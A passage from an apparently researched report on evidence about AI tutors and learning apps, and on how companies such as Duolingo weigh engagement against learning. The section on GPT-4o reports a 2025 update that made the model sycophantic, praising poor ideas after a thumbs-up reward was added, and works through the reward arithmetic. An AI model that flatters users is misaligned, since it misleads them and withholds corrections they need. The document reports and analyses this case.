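The 14 per cent increase across the whole app suggests that children did more than switch from one section to another. But this estimate is much less certain, because it is only twice its standard error. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 28 per cent.

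The engagement score gives 1 point for finishing a story, 0.5 for starting it and 0.3 for opening its description. A child who opens four descriptions and reads nothing scores 1.2, more than a child who finishes a story. These weights could mislead a team that used the score as its objective, but they do not explain the trial's result, because completed stories rose by more than the score did.

Children with unusual tastes gained most, because the editors had chosen stories for typical readers. Children with long reading histories also gained more than newer users, because the algorithm had more data on them. Among children who had never used the personalised section before, the score in that section rose by 87 per cent. But the trial admitted only children who had already interacted with at least 60 stories, so it left out those who hardly open the app, and the precondition argument is mainly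 about those children.

A follow-up paper, *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2026), reports that the trial had 7,750 students and tracks five months of wider deployment. The company offered personalisation only to children above an eligibility threshold, so the researchers compared children just above it with those just below. For children who began receiving personalisation during the deployment, the estimated effect was 2.5 times the trial's. Most of the gain came in the first weeks. Children soon read the stories that suited them best, and the researchers conclude that a shortage of content limits engagement more than algorithm quality does.

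Neither result is a measure of how well the children read. In the 2022 paper, Agrawal and colleagues state that they have no measure of learning and do not know what the children would otherwise have done with the time. Twenty minutes of stories is probably good for a child's English if it replaces a phone game, but may not be if it replaces a book or a conversation with a parent. The trial is good evidence that personalisation can raise use, but it did not test the company's premise that more use improves reading.

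### More use of a reading tutor, but no better reading

Robinson and colleagues did test reading. In two American school districts, they randomly assigned 355 young children either to work alone with an AI literacy tutor or to work with it in a small group led by a human helper. The helpers checked in with the children, encouraged them and fixed technical problems, but did not teach reading. This support took up about half of each 30-minute session, so these children had less time scheduled on the software than those working alone.

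| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 174 | 181 |
| Helpers | After-school staff | Middle school students |
| Minutes a week without a helper | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes a week with a helper | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Stories a week without a helper | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Extra stories a week with a helper | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Gain in reading scores | None detected | None detected |

The number of stories read rose by 71 per cent in one district and 80 per cent in the other, but from a tiny base. Over the whole study, having a helper added about 22 minutes of use per child in District A and 98 minutes in District B. The estimated effects on reading scores were slightly negative and not statistically significant.

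This result is weak evidence against the precondition argument, since use never came near the level at which the provider expects benefits. It does show that scheduling time for a tool is not enough to get children to use it. Nearly half the children working alone never used the tutor, although all were supposed to have two sessions a week. The 74's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors* suggests that some may have found it dull or preferred to ask a teacher.

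The children who did use it tended to be stronger readers already and were less likely to receive special education. If a researcher had compared users with non-users at the end of the year, the users would have read better even if the software had taught them nothing.

### Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee schools

A much larger trial did raise use substantially. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor built into the learning platform Khan Academy and configured to coach students instead of giving them answers. The trial ran for two school years, from 2024 to 2026, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where students who were behind in mathematics already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades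 kept their usual sessions, which in most schools included some other practice software.

Students in the chosen grades averaged 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy, and those in the control grades almost none. Being in a chosen grade raised mathematics scores by 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. The effects over a school year, in standard deviations, were as follows:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
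| Average hours of practice | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| Effect of assignment | 0.020 | 0.084 |
| Implied effect of a full year of participation | 0.024 | 0.142 |

The two effects differ because students left the remedial sessions when their scores improved, but stayed in the analysis. By the second year, only about 60 per cent of the assigned students were in the sessions at any given time, and dividing 0.084 by 0.6 gives 0.14. The 0.142 estimate assumes that the programme affected students only while they attended, and it is too high if they kept benefiting after they left. "Participation" here means being scheduled for the sessions, even if the student never wrote to Khanmigo.

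The second-year effect is statistically significant, but the difference between the years is not, so the table is only weak evidence that more practice produced more learning. The effects were also measured with MAP, the same assessment Khan Academy used to choose each student's exercises, so the practice may have suited that test unusually well. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from the state examination, which was not used to choose exercises.

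The second-year gain was about 0.008 standard deviations per hour of practice. At that rate, the 98 extra minutes in Robinson's District B would have raised scores by about 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting so small an effect would take tens of thousands of children. This is a rough guide because the rate comes from older students doing mathematics, but it explains why a trial of 181 children was unlikely to detect an effect.

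Attendance was 94 per cent in both groups, so students in the chosen grades spent no longer on remedial mathematics but used the sessions differently. The rate therefore does not measure the value of an extra hour of study. The trial shows that structured practice on Khan Academy was somewhat better than whatever it replaced, but it cannot show what would happen if the platform led a student to stay for another hour in the evening.

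### Students rarely asked the AI tutor

The gains are close to the 0.005 to 0.009 standard deviations per hour that an earlier study by Eames and colleagues attributed to Khan Academy practice without Khanmigo, so practice alone could explain them. Students may have used the AI tutor too little for it to add much. In the message logs, 96 per cent of the 563 students whose second-year messages the researchers could match to exercises wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17 per cent of exercise sessions with a mistake.

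| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answers to Khanmigo's own questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| Mathematical questions or steps of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", requests for the answer and similar | 12.6% |
| Off-task | 9.3% |

The short answers are hard to interpret. A student who types "48" when asked for an area may be doing the minimum, or may be responding exactly as intended to a tutor that teaches by asking questions.

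Oreopoulos and Low conclude that engagement is what limits AI tutoring in such schools. This supports the case for engagement goals, but a goal of more minutes would have missed the problem, because the sessions already got students to open the app and they still did not seek help when they were stuck. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor more prominent by opening the chat by default, but the share of sessions containing a student's message did not detectably change.

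In a smaller experiment with one class in the same district, the researchers required some students to consult an AI tutor after each mistake. They found AI help made students more likely to get the next question right. On a short test a week later, the estimated benefit was small and imprecise.

### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known evidence that performance with a tool can differ from learning comes from a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some of them one of two mathematics tutors based on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The paper appeared in PNAS in 2025, but the experiment took place in grades 9 to 11 in Turkey during the 2023–24 school year, according to Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did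 Worse*.

"GPT Base" resembled the ordinary ChatGPT interface. "GPT Tutor" had instructions to give hints instead of answers, and its designers had added input from teachers. A control group had only textbooks and notes. After a lesson, students worked on practice problems with whatever help their group had, and later took an exam on the same material without AI. Setting the control group's score to 100 on each gives:

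| Group | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | About 100 |

Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group on the exam.

A platform that tracked correct answers during practice would have ranked GPT Tutor first, GPT Base second and no AI last. On the exam, GPT Base came last and the other two roughly tied. The practice scores therefore hid the harm that GPT Base did and suggested a large benefit from GPT Tutor that did not appear on the exam.

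Students' own impressions would not have corrected the error. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports a significant mismatch between how much students thought they had learned and how they performed. It also reports that GPT Base users copied answers, including wrong ones, without understanding them, while GPT Tutor users had to attempt the problems themselves.

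The guarded version, GPT Tutor, removed most of the harm, which is a substantial achievement for a change of instructions on the same model. It both withheld answers and used input from teachers, so the comparison with GPT Base cannot show which change mattered more. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary published by Stanford, reports that the experiment covered only about 15 per cent of the curriculum in each grade.

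### Does the result hold for newer models?

GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and later models make fewer mathematical mistakes. This could help students who read the explanations, but it could also make copying more attractive, since the copied answer is more often right. A student who copies a correct answer may be no better prepared for the exam.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three experiments from the same year in which AI assistance improved performance in mathematics and reading, but then reduced persistence and performance once participants had to work without it. Bastani and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern.

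Another experiment found the reverse. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of trials with unassisted tests, describes a laboratory study by Fischer and colleagues of 334 people learning economics. On an exam without AI, those who had unrestricted AI tutoring scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who had no AI tutoring. With restricted access, the gain was 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Participants could earn a reward for doing well on the exam, so they may have had more reason to use the AI to learn than students trying to finish practice problems. If so, the effect of an unrestricted assistant depends heavily on why people use it.

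AI tutors can also do well when the session is designed for teaching. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools, Google's LearnLM drafted messages and a human tutor checked each one before the pupil saw it. These pupils were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new problem than pupils whose human tutor worked alone. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to human or AI tutors, adding new AI models as they became available, and found equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an American test for graduate school. It counted gains as equivalent if they were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, a margin larger than the effect of the Tennessee programme.

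Both studies compare AI with human tutoring in tutor-led sessions. They don't test what happens when students can ask a 2026 model for homework answers, so they can't confirm or overturn the result for GPT Base. A meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in learning between model versions, but its discussion compares ChatGPT-3.5 with ChatGPT-4 and provides little evidence about current systems.

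### What usage logs add

Logs cover far more people than trials do, for longer and in ordinary conditions. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, spanning nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT. Its method relies on differences in how easily problems can be handed to a chatbot and in whether students work under supervision. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they built. The fall in time was a warning sign here because students would have spent those minutes thinking.

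Other logs do not show such a link between activity and knowledge. Lyu and colleagues split each learner's history on Santa, a Korean app for English tests, into early and late halves. They sorted learners into five groups by their early study habits, such as how often they watched videos or revised answers, and checked how well the groups predicted behaviour in the late half.

| Outcome in the late half | Variation that early habits account for |
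|---|---|
| Staying active across sessions | 10.6% |
| Completing items | 2.1% |
| Accuracy on first attempts without help | 0.3% (not significant) |

Learners' early habits gave some indication of who would keep practising, but almost none of who would answer correctly. The amount of practice was no better at predicting accuracy. When the researchers grouped learners only by their numbers of answers, actions and sessions, the groups accounted for about 0.1 per cent of the variation.

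Part of the contrast may come from the measure, which is accuracy on a learner's last 20 unaided first attempts. With so few answers, someone whose true accuracy is 65 per cent will typically score about 11 points too high or too low. Even groups that the researchers formed from learners' right and wrong answers accounted for only 1.7 per cent of the variation. Practice could still help despite the low figures. Weaker learners may practise more because they are weaker, which could cancel out a real benefit, and the outcome is accuracy at the end, not improvement since the start.

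Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, sought a more informative measure of use by analysing 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, where an AI tutor commented on every submission that failed a test. A language model compared each student's next submission with the comments and judged what share of the tutor's sentences had influenced the change, and what share of those the student had applied correctly.

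The course used one tutor in autumn 2024 and another, designed to address common misconceptions, in autumn 2025. Both scored similarly on standard ratings of teaching quality, at about 88 per cent or more on every criterion. But students acted on a larger share of the second tutor's comments in all five assignments, by 9 to 21 percentage points. They also applied the second tutor's comments correctly more often in the first two assignments, but not in the later, harder ones. Different students took the course each year, so the tutor may not be the only cause of these differences.

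Acting on feedback is closer to learning than opening an app is. A tutor cannot teach students much if they ignore its advice, however good the advice looks to an expert. But giving away the answer can raise the rate of correct use, a flaw this measure shares with the solve rate in training with simulated students. When the second tutor revealed the answer, students correctly applied 79.4 per cent of the comments they used, compared with 53.0 per cent when it did not.

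Niousha and colleagues had no test of learning, so they checked their measures against students' ratings of the feedback's helpfulness. They report that acting on feedback was more strongly associated with these ratings than teaching quality was. The difference is small in practice, since a statistical model using only their two measures fitted the ratings about as well as one using only the standard criteria, and both fitted poorly. The mismatch in Turkey is a reason not to treat feeling helped as evidence of learning.

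### Why correlations cannot set the weight

The Tennessee logs allow the most direct comparison of different kinds of use. Among students in the chosen grades, each additional skill mastered per week was associated with an end-of-term score 0.015 standard deviations higher. Each additional chat with Khanmigo per week was associated with a score 0.006 standard deviations higher, but this association fell to about zero once the researchers accounted for skills mastered. After the same adjustment, the association between minutes of practice and scores was also about zero.

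Mastered skills are therefore the best predictor of learning in these logs. A student masters a skill on Khan Academy by answering questions correctly, so the count already reflects what she can do, which also limits what the result proves. Some students will master more skills because they learn quickly, and would have done better on the test with any software. And if chatting with the tutor helps a student master a skill, an analysis that holds skills constant will hide that benefit.

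Randomisation does not separate these explanations either, because the programme raised practice time, mastered skills and chats together. Oreopoulos and Low show that the same gain can be expressed as roughly 0.03 standard deviations per skill mastered per week or 0.04 per weekly chat. A company promoting its chatbot could quote the second figure, although the evidence favours the first explanation.

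Estimates of how much extra use improves learning can be far off when they rely on logs alone. Suppose a keen learner uses an app for five hours and gains 10 points on a test, while a reluctant one uses it for one hour and gains 2. Comparing the two gives 2 points per extra hour. But the keen learner also studies from books and would have gained 8 points with only one hour in the app, so her four extra hours added 2 points in total, or half a point each.

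Now suppose the company considers a feature that adds an hour of use per learner but makes the lessons slightly worse, which takes away 1 point. The feature would cause a net loss of half a point, but using the rate from the logs, the company would calculate a net gain of 1 point. It is often easy to make the same mistake with published results for learning software. Oreopoulos and Low cite a critic, Laurence Holt, who calls this the "5 percent problem" because the strongest effects often come from a small minority of heavy users who chose to use the product that much.

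A company could estimate the right rate by sending streak reminders to a random half of its learners, counting the extra hours that result, and giving everyone the same unaided test a month later. The estimate would apply only to hours that reminders produce. An hour's effect on skill may depend on whether a child spends it on a story she chose, on supervised mathematics or on easy questions to save a streak, in which case a single weight on "time in app" would be wrong for at least some of those hours.

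Even with an accurate rate, the company would have to decide whether the skill gained was worth an hour of the learner's week, and how much weight to give its own benefit from her return.

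## Company disclosures: learning apps and general AI assistants

Whenever a learning software company launches a feature, it decides how to weigh learners' time against its own benefit, but it rarely publishes how it decided. Outsiders seldom see the weights in an objective and almost never see the tests that failed. Companies usually have customers, recruits or investors in mind when they choose what to disclose.

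These disclosures are useful because only the company knows what it measures. Investors can also sue over misleading statements, and an admission that a change had a downside is more believable than a claim of success. But the figures warrant some caution. Duolingo, a language-learning app, had 58.7 million daily users in the second quarter of 2026, according to Customer Experience Dive (2026). The company acknowledges in its *Shareholder letter Q2 2025* (2025) that no independent party has validated its user metrics.

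### How Duolingo counts learning time

Duolingo has published a rough formula for its main proxy for learning, which it calls "time spent learning well":

time spent learning well = minutes on the path + 0.5 × minutes in other lessons

The path is the app's main sequence of lessons, which introduces new material and reviews the old. Lessons outside the path include timed games and extra practice. The 0.5 is an explicit weight, which few companies publish.

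Duolingo arrived at this formula by finding faults in simpler ones. It first counted completed sessions, but this favoured people who repeated short, easy lessons, because a learner with 15 minutes might finish five easy sessions or three hard ones.

The company then counted total minutes of learning. A small group of very active learners dominated this figure, and changes to competitive features such as the leaderboards raised it mostly by getting these learners to do even more. Duolingo therefore began trying to increase the share of learners who spent at least 15 minutes a day. Finally, it gave half weight to minutes spent outside the path because it believed path lessons taught most people more.

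Suppose Jiwoo, the invented learner preparing for an English test, used Duolingo in one of three ways:

| Her evening | Path minutes | Other minutes | Time spent learning well |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lessons | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Timed games | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Timed games for longer | 0 | 25 | 12.5 |

The metric gives ten minutes of new lessons more weight than ten minutes of games. But a feature that replaced those lessons with 25 minutes of games would also raise the metric, so a game that keeps learners playing long enough can make up for its lower weight.

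Duolingo supports favouring the path by citing a study by researchers at Northern Arizona University and East Carolina University, in which the number of completed lessons was the strongest predictor of learning gains. The finding supports counting progress, but it is only a correlation and does not establish that a path minute is worth exactly two others. The study also counted lessons, while the metric counts minutes. If a clearer explanation let Jiwoo finish a lesson in four minutes instead of five, and she then closed the app, the metric would fall although she had learned the same material faster.

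### What the metric does in A/B tests

Duolingo runs hundreds of experiments at a time and needs a measure that responds within days. Bozena Pajak, its vice-president of learning, says in the High Signal podcast interview *Duolingo and the Future of Personalized Education with AI* that learning is too slow to show up in a two-week test and doesn't progress steadily. A change may raise learners' accuracy at first but leave them worse off later. Her team therefore also tracks retention, time spent learning and the difficulty of the material learners can handle.

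One Duolingo experiment shows how the metric influences product design. Learners earn experience points (XP), which determine their leaderboard rank, and some collected XP in bulk by repeating easy activities. Duolingo tried giving more XP for lessons on the path. A partial adjustment added about 1.1 million minutes a day and a full one about 1.8 million. The larger increase is less than three seconds a day for each of the 40.5 million people who used the app daily in late 2024. The change probably also redirected some existing effort towards new material, but the published result does not separate the two effects.

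The company has also reported an unsuccessful test, in which it shortened lessons hoping people would do more of them, but its "time spent learning well" metric fell. Adding new content to the path always raised the metric. Pajak, by contrast, says on the podcast that shorter, more frequent lessons repeatedly led to better learning and engagement. The two accounts may be about different lesson lengths, since she compares five-minute lessons with ones of 15 or 20 minutes. Without the test results, an outsider can't tell whether the metric conflicts with the learning scientists' view.

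Duolingo also runs slower studies that come closer to measuring skill gain. Pajak describes recruiting learners who have finished a particular part of a course, preferably people who report using nothing else, and giving them independent tests. People tested in 2024 scored much higher than people who had reached the same point in 2020. This is encouraging, but the two groups were not randomly assigned. The studies also include only learners who finished the section, so average scores could have risen because more of the weaker learners quit.

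Duolingo may soon have a faster way to measure skill. Learners can talk to an AI character by video in the app, and the company has begun using these conversations to estimate how well they speak. If the estimates prove accurate, Duolingo could compare two versions of a lesson by what learners can say. It would still have to account for learners who never make a call and those who only get better at talking to that character.

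### Retention as the limit

Duolingo's staff handbook (2025) puts long-term user retention first. In it, the company argues that learning a language takes regular practice over a long time, so learners get more from the app the longer they stay. It adds that people eventually leave a product that fails to teach them. Elsewhere, the company says of learners that "they can't learn if they churn".

Duolingo's handbook describes several guardrails, including firm limits on notifications that apply even when sending more would raise the number of daily users in the short term. The company does not publish these limits. The handbook also says Duolingo found that it could show one advertisement after each lesson without affecting retention, but that showing more would drive people away.

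These limits spare learners some interruptions, but the company stops adding advertisements when people start to leave, not when they start to learn less. A limit based on retention also protects learning when the two fall together, but it would allow a feature that keeps people coming back while teaching them little.

The handbook describes one decision that put teaching ahead of the usual metrics. Before 2022, learners could choose among topics and move on after completing only the first level of each. Duolingo replaced this with the path, which everyone follows in order. Daily users and revenue did not immediately improve, but the company kept the change because it favoured mastery over racing through easy lessons to maintain a streak. Pajak says that learning outcomes then improved more than her team had expected. The case suggests that Duolingo's managers will sometimes act on their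 judgement about learning without support from short-term metrics. The change involved no reported loss of users, so it does not show how many users they would give up for better learning.

In the essay *Lessons From The Green Owl* (2026), an employee who joined Duolingo in early 2022 writes that the company launches a change only if it is neutral or positive on most metrics, and almost never launches one that raises engagement but hurts learning. The learning measures include how fast people progress through a course and how often they answer correctly. This rule is also a guardrail, but "almost never" allows exceptions, and the employee gives no threshold.

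The employee defends the company's reluctance to teach explicit grammar by saying that a feature that helps five people and repels 95 reduces total learning. Whether it does depends on how much each group gains or loses. If a grammar exercise raised five learners' scores by 30 points each and lowered the other 95 learners' scores by one point each, total learning would rise by 55 points. The argument is sound if the 95 quit altogether, but "repels" could also mean that they enjoy the app a little less. The company may know whether they quit, since it can see who leaves.

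### From hearts to energy

The clearest reported conflict between Duolingo's goals concerns a limit on free use. Free users had five hearts and lost one for each mistake. When the hearts ran out, they had to practise, watch an advertisement or wait several hours. Paying subscribers had unlimited hearts. In 2025 the company began replacing hearts with "energy", a battery that runs down as people do exercises.

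| | Hearts | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| What uses it up | Mistakes | Every exercise, right or wrong |
| How answers can restore it | By practising | By getting several right in a row |
| Who is likely to run out | Beginners and people attempting hard material | People who study for a long time |

The change had a plausible educational purpose. Duolingo wrote in its announcement that beginners were twice as likely to run out of hearts mid-lesson. According to the employee's essay, energy would also let the company set harder material without hurting retention, because a wrong answer would no longer bring the learner closer to being locked out. If so, the old limit had created part of the conflict between difficulty and retention.

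Both systems also exist to sell subscriptions, and the employee calls them the app's main monetisation lever. When a limit stops a willing learner from practising until she pays or waits, the company gives up some learning time for revenue, even if the limit has other effects.

The employee reports that when the energy system launched, active users and subscription bookings rose while total time spent learning fell. The company had expected some losses. It had tuned the old system, hearts, through hundreds of experiments, so any replacement was likely to do worse at first, and managers knew that energy would be worse for heavy free users who rarely made mistakes. They recorded in advance that they intended to launch even if some results were slightly negative. Teams then ran dozens of experiments to make energy perform as well as hearts had.

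This is one person's account, and it gives no figures. In its letter to shareholders for the second quarter of 2025, Duolingo instead reported that energy increased daily users, *median* time spent learning well and the share of people who subscribed on iPhones and iPads. It added that it had rarely seen a feature move more than one of these. The letter does not mention a fall in total time.

Both reports can be true. In this invented example, energy brings in a sixth learner and shortens the sessions of the keenest one:

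| | Daily minutes of each learner | Learners | Median | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts | 4, 6, 10, 20, 60 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Energy | 6, 8, 12, 12, 20, 34 | 6 | 12 | 92 |

Total study time falls even though the typical learner studies for longer and there are more learners. The company and the employee may also have been describing different dates, devices or measures, since the measure "time spent learning well" counts some minutes at half weight.

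Duolingo distrusted total time as a metric because a few studious users dominated it. A median solves that problem, but it does not show a loss that affects only those users. Duolingo's article on the metric suggests that they were already doing more than enough. That may be true of someone who is mainly collecting points, but not of someone who has a visa interview in a month and cannot afford a subscription.

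Press coverage confirms that some committed users disliked energy, but it doesn't establish how many. A writer for Android Authority (2025) gave up a streak of more than 700 days because of it. Complaints like hers are weak evidence about the average user, and Duolingo has some reason to discount them. The employee recalls that people threatened to leave in large numbers over the path in 2022, but the data showed that they used the app about as much as before. The employee's lesson is to trust revealed preferences over stated ones. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive users is a reason not to apply that lesson too widely, because people who keep using an app are not always better off for it.

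If the employee is right, the launch implies that managers valued the extra users and bookings more than the lost minutes, at least for a few months. It doesn't show how much they valued learning itself, because fewer minutes of harder material might have taught people as much, and nobody outside the company has seen a test of what free users knew before and after.

### A stated price for growth

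Duolingo has put a figure on a different trade-off, between revenue and user growth. In a shareholder letter attached to Duolingo's *Form 8-K/A* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, chief executive Luis von Ahn wrote that the company had raised revenue per user mainly by adding small amounts of friction, such as more advertisements and prompts to subscribe. He believed this was part of the reason user growth had slowed. Duolingo would therefore give up more than $50 million of bookings in 2026, about five percentage points of growth, to improve the free version.

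The letter is unusually open about the tradeoff between revenue and user growth, and it came with a forecast of lower profit margins that investors were unlikely to welcome. But it includes no estimate of how many users the $50 million would bring, so readers cannot calculate the cost per user. Revenue and growth are also both goals of the platform. Learners benefit from fewer interruptions, but the letter includes no estimate of how much they will learn.

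The plan also included better teaching. The company would offer its AI video conversations on a cheaper subscription, reaching about ten times as many people, and give free users more speaking practice. Its targets were 100 million daily users in 2028 and course material up to an upper-intermediate level. The second target concerns what the app contains, not what learners can do.

Duolingo's other incentives point the same way. According to Customer Experience Dive, the retention measure Duolingo watches most is the proportion of current daily users who return the next day, which rose by about one percentage point in a year. Small changes in this rate matter. If users have a constant 90 per cent chance of returning each day, an average run of daily use lasts ten days. At 91 per cent, it lasts about eleven.

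In June 2026 Duolingo invited people who had lost their longest streak to win it back by completing three lessons. On its earnings call for that quarter, the company reported that more than 15 million learners did so and that they were staying longer than other returning users usually do (Duolingo, 2026). People who had once kept a long streak and were willing to do three lessons to recover it were probably more committed to begin with, so the comparison exaggerates the campaign's effect. It also doesn't measure how much they remembered after their absence.

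Later that year the company set aside $11.4 million for a staff bonus that depended on daily users growing by at least 25 per cent in the fourth quarter, according to International Business Times' *Duolingo Stock Skyrockets as Accelerating User Growth and Raised Revenue Forecast Revive* (2026). The bonus gives employees a reason to favour use when it conflicts with other goals. Guardrails on learning may limit this effect, but employees also have a reason to weaken or work around them.

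The priorities have also shifted over time. The weight given to each can change from one quarter to the next, and learners never see it. In announcing its third-quarter results, Duolingo (2026) reaffirmed its priorities of better teaching and user growth, and cited growth in every region and subject as evidence that the strategy was working. It then said that it would gradually emphasise bookings more.

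### How a thumbs-up changed GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, its general AI assistant. Users soon noticed that the model praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything, a behaviour called sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, and in May it published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

Developers train such models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable reply to an accurate one. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

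The main signal can lose influence even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student shows the assistant a proof with a mistake in it:

| Reply | Main reward | Predicted user feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the mistake | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Praises the proof | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With the main reward alone, training favours the correction. If the developer keeps the main reward's weight at 1 and adds user feedback with a weight of w, the totals are 0.8 + 0.3w for the correction and 0.6 + 0.9w for praise, so training favours praise once w is above one third. OpenAI did not publish its weights, so outsiders cannot tell how heavily it weighted user feedback.

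OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it on the basis of the evaluations and A/B tests. The company later called this the wrong decision and said that it would in future be willing to block a launch over such concerns, even when A/B tests looked good.

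OpenAI's account documents a hidden conflict between users' approval and the quality of replies in a product that students use widely. The evidence is fairly strong because the company was describing its own mistake, though it chose what to include and gave its own explanation of the cause. A thumbs-up does not measure time in the app, and OpenAI did not report adding a reward for retention. No one measured how the episode affected learning, but a student who is told that a faulty proof is excellent has at least lost a chance to correct it.

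### What the developers say they aim for

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it did not judge success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people did what they came to do. It also said it paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. Like retention measures in learning apps, this one is ambiguous. A student may return every day because the assistant has taught her well, or because she can no longer start an essay without it.

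OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, tells them not to flatter users. Versions since late 2025 also tell them to support people's ties to the wider world instead of encouraging emotional dependence, and not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. These rules cover what the model should do in a conversation, but they don't specify which metrics product managers use to choose between two models that both comply.

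Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses engagement more directly, stating that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. Under the constitution, people can rely on Claude for some tasks, but Claude should consider whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, someone who needs a working program may not want to learn how it works, but someone who has said she wants to improve her own skills should get a different kind of help.

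This resembles the desire theories of wellbeing that count only what a person would want under better conditions, and it has the same practical difficulty. Claude has to infer from a few messages whether Jiwoo would, on reflection, want the answer or the exercise. The constitution calls for judgement in weighing wellbeing against other considerations and sets no numerical weights.

A written aim is still useful because it gives users a standard for criticising the company, and developers can use the text in training. But there is reason to ask for results as well, since the theory of weighted rewards implies that even a published weight may have little effect on behaviour. A developer could report how often its assistant flatters people, gives away answers to students who asked for hints, or keeps a conversation going after answering the user's question.

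### Study modes

All three of the largest American developers introduced a mode for students in 2025.

| Mode | What it does | Evidence on learning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's study mode (July 2025) | Asks guiding questions, gives hints and checks understanding | The launch announcement offered students' impressions but no test results |
| Google's Guided Learning (August 2025) | Breaks a topic into steps, with questions, images and quizzes | A trial of LearnLM, the model family behind it, in supervised tutoring |
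| Anthropic's learning mode (April 2025) | Asks questions that lead students to reason for themselves | The launch announcement gave no test results |

None of the launch announcements stated how much weight learning was given relative to speed, satisfaction or return visits. OpenAI said that study mode ran on instructions written with teachers and other specialists, and that it planned to train the behaviour into its models later. Instructions were quicker to revise but led to some inconsistency and mistakes between conversations. The Turkish trial of two GPT-4 tutors suggested that instructions can matter a good deal.

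The most relevant published trial is Google's British one, in which human tutors checked every message that LearnLM drafted. It provides little evidence about students who use the Gemini app alone the night before a deadline.

OpenAI let students switch study mode on and off during a conversation. This largely answers the objection that the mode is paternalistic, but it also means that students decide again how much weight to give learning each time a problem gets hard, when a direct answer is most tempting. Developers could learn a lot from what students do then. If most leave the mode after their second wrong attempt, good scores for its teaching, measured on complete conversations, would be based on an experience that few students have.

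Offering a separate learning mode implies that the developers thought the ordinary assistant could teach better, but did not want to make everyone work for an answer. That division is sensible for a product that also serves people who just need a spreadsheet fixed, but it disadvantages students who never find the learning mode.

### Official rules on engagement-seeking design

Some official rules restrict design that seeks engagement at users' expense, but they differ in force and few are specific to education.

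Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to materially distort people's behaviour. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". A streak reminder that leads a learner to spend ten minutes on easy questions would almost certainly fall outside it.

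Britain's Children's Code deals more directly with ordinary product design. The Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, issued it in 2020 for online services that children are likely to use. It tells companies not to use children's data in ways "shown to be detrimental to their wellbeing", and its guidance on that standard discusses reward loops, notifications and other features that extend use. The code has statutory backing, and the regulator must take it into account when enforcing data protection law. But it regulates only the use of personal data, and the words "shown to be" leave room for dispute when nobody has studied a feature's effects.

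The most specific document is the Department for Education's *Generative AI: product safety standards*, which the department expanded in January 2026 for products used in English schools and colleges. The standards address manipulation, including flattery and steering users towards prolonged use for commercial gain, and the risk that a tool does pupils' thinking for them. They are guidance and carry no fines of their own. They influence suppliers in practice through purchasing, since a school can refuse a product whose supplier cannot show that it meets them.

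These rules set limits but let companies decide how much weight to give learning and engagement within them. A supplier could comply with every rule and still choose the version of a lesson that brings more pupils back but teaches them slightly less, provided both versions were acceptable. To detect that choice, a school would need the supplier's A/B test results and a measure of what pupils can do when they aren't using the product.
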